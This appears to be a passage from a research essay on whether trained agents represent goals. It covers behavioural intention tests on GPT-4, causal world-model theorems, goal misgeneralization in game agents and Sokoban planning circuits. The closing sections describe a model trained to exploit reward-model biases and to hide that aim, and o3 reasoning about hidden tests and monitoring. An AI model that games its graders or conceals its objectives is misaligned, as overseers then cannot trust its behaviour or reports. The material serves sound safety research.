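Agent E intends to eat by the behavioural test, though it represents nothing about light and food. It has A's link from light to walking, plus a second link that switches the first one off when it has food, so it stays put if the keeper delivers a meal. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and that it suits systems better the more they resemble rational agents. E would not be robustly optimal if the keeper started putting food in the dark alcove.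 The theorem therefore excludes cases like E only by assuming that the agent already responds correctly when the meaning of the cue changes.

### The GPT-4 tests

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Their method was to give it a prompt, add a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and see whether its answer changed in meaning. (They also judged that an agent trained on the video game CoinRun had not intended to get the coin.)

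In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas. If the user mentioned apples instead, it kept hinting. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user toward "monkey" and then changed its hints.

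The translation test went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user knew how.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or perhaps it understood the text all along, and naming C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think the verdict may be right on the second reading.

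The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A better experiment would include a third prompt that names C-4 but says the user does *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, the guaranteed outcome would not be what changed its answer. The aspirin test has a milder version of this problem, because a user who has called an ambulance has also shown that they take the symptoms seriously.

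### Changing what the light means

To find out whether C takes the light as a sign, we have to change the relation between light and food, and C has to know about the change. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe interventions of this kind in *Discovering Agents*, where they define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse knows this, it should try to go left.

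Kenton and colleagues also show how to separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Similarly, if food were equally likely in either alcove, C would stop caring which one was lit, while B would still care.

They prove that their method recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

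- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents choose optimally after every change.
- They break ties in a fixed order.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

On this account, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently. Likewise, a network that has finished reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent, but its training process is. A network that adapts when someone tells it that its actions now have different effects would presumably be an exception.

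However, Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn of a change through repeated trials. If A is still learning, it will adapt too, simply because it is rewarded in new places. To separate A from C, we have to inform the agent of the change without rewarding any of its actions.

One way is to have the agent watch through a window for several weeks while the keeper puts food in the dark alcove nine days out of ten. It can't walk anywhere and gets none of this food. Then we let it into the room and record only its first choice. For C, the two alcoves have now swapped values.

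| Agent | Keeper delivers food where it stands | Agent has watched the odds reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: direct cue response | Walks to the light | Walks to the light |
| B: values the light | Walks to the light | Walks to the light |
| C: takes light as a sign of food | Stays put | Walks to the dark alcove |
| D: A's link plus idle knowledge | Walks to the light | Walks to the light |
| E: A's link, switched off by food | Stays put | Walks to the light |

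An agent might also go to the dark alcove because dark alcoves became attractive while it watched, much as the pigeon's pecking followed the relation between light and food. We can check for this by varying the odds and the effort. If the food is in the lit alcove with probability q and either walk subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome, C should switch to the dark alcove when q falls below 0.5. If the walk to the dark alcove subtracts 0.5 instead, C should switch only when (1 − q) − 0.5 is greater than q − 0.2, that is, when q is below 0.35. An agent that goes wherever it has seen food more often would still switch at 0.5.

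### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use switching points like these to prove a more general result. They consider an agent that is told about a change in its environment and responds with the best policy for the changed environment. If it can do this for enough changes, its policies contain a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility.

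Their first theorem assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect utility through the environment, and that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. The agent must respond optimally to every *mixture of local interventions*. A local intervention sets, shifts or otherwise transforms a variable's value independently of all other variables, and a mixture is a random choice among such interventions. The observer must also know the utility function. Under these conditions, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The only exceptions are finely tuned ones, such as those where a variable affects how much utility varies but not its average.

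The alcove example shows how the proof works. The left lamp is on. The keeper's plan for the day determined which lamp was lit, and it also puts food on the left with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. The keeper announces that, with probability x, the food will go on the right regardless of the plan. The chance of food on the left is then p(1 − x). As x rises, C goes left until x reaches 4/9, and then starts going right. At that point the two sides must be equally likely, so p × 5/9 = 1/2, and the observer can conclude that p = 0.9.

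The second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the recovered model is approximately correct. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak causal links. A third theorem states the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies.

These theorems don't cover tasks where the agent's choice changes its surroundings and thereby its utility. The alcove task is one of these if we model eating as a result of walking. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such tasks. The version in their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires optimal policies, a known utility function, prior knowledge of the variables immediately around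 the decision, and a diagram in which every arrow affects the probabilities.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent's policy involves no randomness. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, including either-or combinations of such sequences, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone with an error of at most

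√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for n = 11 and 0.045 for n = 101.

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose an alcove door opens nine times in ten. We ask the agent *either* to press a red button and then see the door open at most 8 times in 10 tries, *or* to press a green button and then see it open more than 8 times. "More than 8" has probability 0.74, so a good agent presses green. If we change the 8 to a 9, "at most 9" has probability 0.65, so the agent presses red. We can estimate how often the door opens from the threshold at which the agent switches buttons.

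This doesn't work for agents that need to achieve their goals in a single step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. Their theorem also implies less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's. An agent could achieve every goal in the original room without knowing whether the lamp brings the food or just accompanies it, but it would need to know this if someone else started switching the lamp on.

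*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an agent cannot have some success at *every* goal if it is less than optimal, chooses without randomness and considers only the current state. But success on a suitable subset of goals can still certify the agent's model of a particular transition. Similarly, in a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered probabilities had low error on average.

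Other work relaxes the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent draws distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals. If the lamp made no difference to any of C's goals, C's success would not be evidence that it knew what the light meant.

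### Whether the agent consults the model

An observer might be able to recover a model from an agent's policy even if the agent never uses one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, makes the same criticism of the earlier theorem. It compares that theorem to proofs that anyone with consistent preferences behaves *as if* maximising a utility function, which don't show that the person has such a function in mind.

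A lookup table, like the one that could replace a game-playing program's search, might list a choice for every value of x the keeper could announce, with left for values below 4/9 and right for values above it. An observer could recover the 0.9 from this table as easily as from C, but no entry gives how often light goes with food.

Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so a lookup table covering them all would soon be impossibly large. An agent that handles all these goals with limited memory probably works out its choices from something the goals share, rather than looking them up. But the proof by Richens and colleagues requires an agent to succeed on only n suitable goals for each probability, and a fairly small table could cover those. Weakening the theorem's assumptions makes it apply to more agents, but also makes it weaker evidence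 that any of them consults a model.

The opposite can happen too, and D is an example. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might know a lot about its environment but plan badly, and that a probe might then find knowledge that their method misses.

The more direct test is still to overwrite the stored odds. Richens and colleagues worry that this is circular as evidence that an agent has a world model, because expecting consistent behaviour after the change already assumes a causal model. The objection would be fair if researchers assumed the consistency, but they can check for it. If overwriting C's 0.9 with 0.1 moves its switching points to where the new odds put them, for every cost and every announced x, then C was using that number. To get the same result from the table, someone would have to rewrite its entries one by one.

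## What trained game-playing agents follow and what they represent

We can overwrite C's 0.9 because we built C and know where it stores that number. A trained neural network contains millions of numbers that nobody has labelled. Researchers have studied game-playing networks by moving things around in the games and by altering the networks' internal activity.

### Four games that separate the cue from the reward

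Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained neural networks by trial and error on simple video games. A program generated 100,000 levels for each game so that the agents couldn't memorise routes. During training, another feature tended to accompany the reward, and the researchers then separated the two.

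In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude program that just moved right, sometimes jumping, which got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The coin may still have had a weak influence on behaviour, though. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would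 miss an invisible coin, and their agent missed the visible one less often.

The agent might have been responding directly to a cue by moving right, or pursuing the wall that always stood beside the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. An agent that valued the wall would have stopped there or come back.

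This agent is much more capable than agent A, which gets stuck at a barrier, but a large collection of links from what it sees to how it moves could also get it over pits and past enemies. A level whose only route to the right begins with a long walk to the left would better test whether it pursues the right-hand end or just tends to move right.

The network's *actor* output chooses the moves, and its *critic* output estimates future reward, which helps to train the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic had therefore learned to assign a high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The critic's estimate has no influence on the moves after training,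 so inferring the agent's goal from it would have given the wrong answer.

In the first maze task, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The corner looks more like a valued cue than the result of a rule like "move up and right", because each new maze is a barrier test in which the mouse has to find a different winding route, and it does. Letting the cheese appear in a larger region during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

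In the second maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed anywhere in the maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. As with the frog, several descriptions of the target fit the training equally well, here "yellow thing", "diagonal line" and "yellow diagonal line". The choice shows that colour mattered more than shape, but it doesn't show whether yellow triggers approach or is something the agent pursues. Choosing the gem counts as a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

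In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a level with six keys and three chests, the agent needed only three keys, but it routinely collected all six before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was already carrying.

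Surplus keys serve as a devaluation test, because an agent that represented keys as a means of opening chests would stop collecting them once it had enough. This agent kept collecting them, so it seems to have come to value the keys themselves, which were originally a means to open chests. The agent could also be responding directly to anything that looks like a key, but its detours through the maze to fetch keys make that less likely.

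Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward. In the second, it is a "device" that responds in a fixed way to whatever it observes. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and the first explanation predicts its path better. They tested the definition on artificial paths through a grid. A path that headed efficiently for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-pursuing agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered until it hit a memorised route. But their device could detect only what kind of square was in front of it, so a device with richer responses might have explained the efficient path well too. The definition also covers only the agent's behaviour, not what it represents.

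### Two explanations that fit the same levels

CoinRun could have taught the agent that going right leads to the coin and the coin leads to reward, or just that going right leads to reward. Both lessons make the same predictions in the training levels, so no amount of further training on such levels would favour the first. Running right came before reward every time, so training strengthened it.

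The network need not contain either summary. Like agent A, it may just have a strong tendency to move in one direction, without any belief about where that leads.

Armstrong and colleagues addressed this ambiguity with an algorithm that compared the rewarded training levels with unrewarded footage from 50 new ones. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two images. An agent trained further on the coin reward function got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, and went back for it where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall.

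Slightly more varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This is surprising because an agent that ignored coins would lose less than 1% of its reward (0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009) if it still ran into about 55% of the misplaced ones. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

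Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural test of intention to both kinds of agent, checking whether each changed its policy when an outcome was guaranteed. The standard agent kept heading for the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. The agent with varied training stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so they concluded that it had intended to get the coin.

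They acknowledge that they couldn't check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, so the first verdict means only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own. Putting a coin in front of an agent also isn't quite the same as guaranteeing that the agent gets it. Crediting the agent with the coin at the start and letting the level run on would match their definition more closely.

Even the agent that collects coins everywhere could be pursuing them for their own sake, as agent B pursues light, rather than acting like agent C. The experiments can't rule this out because they never change what a coin is worth.

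### A ladder of evidence

Evidence from inside a network can support four increasingly strong claims:

1. A probe can decode information about the target, such as its location.
2. Changing that information changes the agent's next action.
3. The change redirects a whole course of behaviour, such as a route through a maze.
4. The network represents how the cue bears on the goal, as well as where the cue is, and its behaviour depends on that representation.

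Even agent A satisfies the first three claims. It has a percept of the lamp, so a probe could decode which alcove is lit. If we altered that percept so that the lamp seemed to be on the other side, A would walk to the other alcove. B, C and D would do the same, because altering the percept has the same effect as moving the lamp. Only the fourth claim distinguishes C, whose behaviour would also change if we left the percept alone and overwrote the odds.

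### Decoding the target

In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose (2023) looked for what Colognese calls *internal target information*. An agent that reliably reaches a target must use information about that target to tell actions that lead there from actions that don't. An overseer who could read this information might discover a bad goal before the agent achieved it. The argument that such an agent must have this information is sound, but it requires little of the agent, since even a thermostat contains its target temperature.

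Colognese and Jose trained probes on three maze networks: one that pursued cheese, one that went to the top right corner, and one with random weights. The probes decoded the cheese's location better from the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from the same layers of the other two. When the maze also contained a red gem, the probes decoded the gem's location from the cheese-seeking network about as well as from the random one. The cheese-seeking network seems to have kept information about the cheese's location and largely discarded information about the gem's.

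A probe measures how easily information can be extracted from a layer. The researchers had first described their probes as measuring how much information each layer has about the cheese, but a reader pointed out that no layer can have more of it than the original image. So comparing a probe's score with scores from other networks, or from the raw image, matters more than getting a high score.

Colognese and Jose didn't intervene on the networks, so their evidence supports only the first of the four claims. They also note that the method can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", since an agent needs the cheese's location for either. The method also couldn't identify the goal of the network that went to the corner, because all three networks kept track of the corner.

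### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied and intervened on one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had found cheese only in the top right 5 × 5 squares during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the top right corner. In mazes where the two routes split, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

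Three distances in the maze predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer on the screen, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent judging the effort of the walk should consider only the steps, because it can't go through walls. So this network, unlike C, doesn't seem to weigh food against the effort of reaching it.

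Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the next action mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry other information.

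The researchers then changed a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to mark an empty square as if it had cheese. The mouse often walked there and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control by the typical probability of each correct step towards a chosen square, which averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. But if every step of a ten-step route had the same probability, the mouse would go straight to the square only 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

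In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to that corner when added but had no effect when subtracted. If each vector controlled how strongly the network pursued a target, we would expect both adding and subtracting it to change the mouse's behavior. The researchers report that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese.

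These edits support the third claim because they redirect whole routes, although unreliably. But they change the network's representation of where the cheese is, not of what cheese is good for. A network in which the sight of cheese simply triggers approach would respond in the same way.

### Changing the goal by changing the weights

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush tried to give an agent an entirely different goal. The agent was a network with about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The game has many subgoals, which might lead an agent to represent the one it is currently pursuing.

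Bush first trained probes to predict the agent's current goal from its internal activity. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's raw observations, since what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the next sensible goal obvious. When he used the directions from the first probes to push the agent's activity toward another goal, the agent didn't pursue that goal.

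Changing the weights worked much better. Bush trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Somewhere between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new task.

The transplants redirected long stretches of play, but this doesn't mean that Bush had found a representation of a goal. His weights came from an agent already trained on the new reward, so it isn't surprising that they carried over the new behaviour. More interestingly, he needed few of them. He suggests that they strengthen existing associations, such as those involved in gathering coal, and that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals instead of a general planner that could work towards any goal. If so, the agent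 is closer to a large collection of A's links than to C. But his probes could find only information in a simple linear form, so they may have missed a goal that the network represents another way.

### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that a trained network represents more than a target's location comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, and it runs its layers three times before each move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such networks represent where boxes will go, refine these plans over time and act on them.

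Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both far more accurately from the network's activity than from the raw board. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's plan. The plan became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

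To see whether the agent acts on this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the agent's activity to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random changes of about the same size. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

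| Layer altered | Agent takes the long way | With random changes | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This control was much more reliable than what Mini and colleagues achieved in the cheese maze. The intervention also worked differently, by changing the agent's plan for getting from the boxes to the targets while leaving both where they were. But the researchers had to mark the short route as "never" at every step, so the agent was being steered continuously and had not simply adopted a new plan.

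Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network makes its plans. Many of its channels each stand for one direction. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will be pushed right. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The box has to be pushed right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first marks column 2 because of the box and column 5 because of the target. Its weights then spread the activity forward to column 3 and back to column 4, until the two parts meet. If a wall is in the way, negative activity spreads back along the path and erases it, which lets another path take over. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

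To check this account, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. When the researchers edited the box channels to make the agent take a different action of their choosing, it did so 86.3% of the time. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

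Although the training was model-free, these weights contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after each push. This brings the network closer to the fourth claim than any of the others. It represents a push as a means of getting a box to a target, and that representation guides its actions.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They have good evidence for the internal search, but their claim that the path channels also act as a learned value function is less secure. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a value function should give longer paths lower values, but the activity in these channels doesn't reflect a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path anyway, because activity spreads only a few squares at a time and a shorter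 path connects first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The agent therefore has a represented reason for pushing a box to the right, but only a mechanistic reason for preferring the shorter path.

The Sokoban network's model of the game is also fixed in the weights, whereas C can learn that a door has jammed and revise what it expects from a walk. Strengthening the weights that encode the model affects how far a plan can extend, but not what the agent expects each push to do. To show that the network uses its model as C uses its odds, researchers could instead edit those weights to encode a different result for a push and check whether the agent's plans change accordingly.

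Sokoban can't test whether a network takes a cue as *evidence*, because the targets are always visible and their meaning never changes. A better game would have several identical boxes, one with a reward inside, and a lamp that marks either that box or a wrong one. Before each level, the agent would watch a demonstration of which rule applied. Researchers could then look for the network's record of the rule and reverse it without changing how the network perceives the lamp. If the agent went to a different box on its first move, and went back to the original one when they restored the record, its reason for following the lamp would be a represented one.

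## What language models represent about their goals and graders

A language model can get its goal from its prompt, so researchers know what it is supposed to pursue before they look inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a test of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, with the goal given in the prompt. The model read a text version of a maze and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to winding corridors.

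The researchers mirrored the mazes, rotated them, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on anything like the CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the right.

A useless key did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The effect seems weak, since the model often takes the route with the key when both are equally short but otherwise rarely goes to get it. Still,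 an agent that represented keys only as a means of opening doors would show no such effect.

### Mistakes that fit a bad map

To find out what the model represented about the maze, the researchers gave a probe some of the model's internal activity and the coordinates of a square. The probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was correct for about 70% of squares. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11 × 11 mazes, where a simpler linear probe reached 39.1%. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was much worse at locating walls.

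The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched this decoded map.

| Maze size | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
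| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded map accounted for 57.9% of the wrong moves. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Agent C makes the same kind of mistake when the keeper secretly reverses the arrangement.

The 57.9% should be compared with a chance baseline, though. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so about half of all wrong moves would be correct on a map with the goal in a random place. In nearly open mazes, 88.4% of wrong moves were correct on the decoded map, far above that baseline. In the tightest mazes, where usually only one move is right, the figure was 37.4%, against perhaps a quarter for a random map. At every maze size, the model's moves also fitted the real maze at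 least as well as they fitted the decoded map, so the probe can't have recovered exactly the map the model uses, if it uses one.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy on the first move was 41.5% before the model wrote out any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The model seems to start with a rough map and a rough plan, and to end up representing mainly its next move.

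It is still unclear whether the model uses this information. In preliminary experiments, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the maze and transplanted the resulting activity into the original run. This changed the model's choice only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it answered. The first replacement is much like editing the maze, and the second is much like giving the model a different answer. Transplants into a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, had no effect. The study therefore supports only the weakest claim on the ladder of internal evidence, that a probe can decode the information.

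### Rewarded habits and beliefs about reward

The maze model gets its goal from a prompt, but developers also shape language models by rewarding them. A *grader*, such as a set of software tests or another model, scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a model has come to end its answers with film recommendations because its grader scored them highly. Two explanations would fit its answers equally well. Training may simply have strengthened the habit, as it strengthened A's link, or the model may represent film recommendations as something graders reward and add them for that reason.

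An experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) can help to separate these possibilities. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated it with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the networks that often act as graders. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place.

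Next, the researchers collected several answers to each of many prompts and scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited. They trained the model to favour the two best answers over the two worst. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing examples where any of them was relevant. Finally, they trained the model to hide what it was doing.

The test covered ten biases, five that training had rewarded and five that it hadn't, with 100 prompts for each bias. Training on the pairs of answers made the model exploit both groups more, and the model kept doing so after it learned to hide its aim.

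Suppose chocolate was one of the five. Training never favoured an answer for containing chocolate, so nothing strengthened a direct link between recipes and chocolate. Chocolate's only connection to film recommendations, for example, is that the documents say reward models score both highly. If rewarding film recommendations makes the model add chocolate to recipes, the model is probably using what it read about chocolate, much as C used what it had learned about the red flag.

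The documents alone can't explain this, because the later training raised the rates further. But the model may have learned to do any odd thing it had read about, regardless of who was said to like it. To check, the researchers showed the model several news articles, including one that mentioned a preference for something like bullet points, and then asked about a different article. The preference belonged either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that acts to get reward should follow the preference more often when it belongs to a reward model. Llama barely did, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama replication is therefore good evidence that the model generalises from what it read, but only weak evidence that it does so because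 of reward.

The result also depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the five untrained biases *less* than before. They suspect that their filter missed some answers that could have exploited one of the five but didn't, and that the model learned to do the same. Training on comparisons between good and bad answers avoids this problem, because both answers in a pair tend to leave the same bias unexploited.

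To obtain high-scoring answers, the researchers had told the model to maximise the reward model's score and had begun its responses with a statement of that goal. They removed the instruction and the planning before training, but a represented reason had already helped to produce the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can come to act on beliefs about what graders like, but not that ordinary reinforcement leads to this.

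It also isn't clear that the model's habits share a single aim. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appeared both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about the biases, but it also appeared with chemistry terms, and they didn't test its effects. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report what they have learned to do. With it, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours but never reported trying to get high scores. The model may have no such aim, or the add-on may not enable it to report one, since the add-on was trained on models with one behaviour each.

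### Changing what the model believes its grader wants

Some models write about their graders even when no one has given them the idea. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the company's reasoning model o3 early in its training, before any safety training. As reinforcement learning continued, the model reasoned more and more about rewards, hidden tests and monitoring that its task hadn't mentioned. In one test, such reasoning increased even though the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

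A model can think about a grader without acting because of it, so *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separately scores whether a model's reasoning mentions a grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply. Researchers have to change a model's belief about the grader to find out what that belief causes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and uses its beliefs about what the grader rewards to guide its behaviour. This is almost exactly what it means to have a represented reason, with the grader's approval as the goal.

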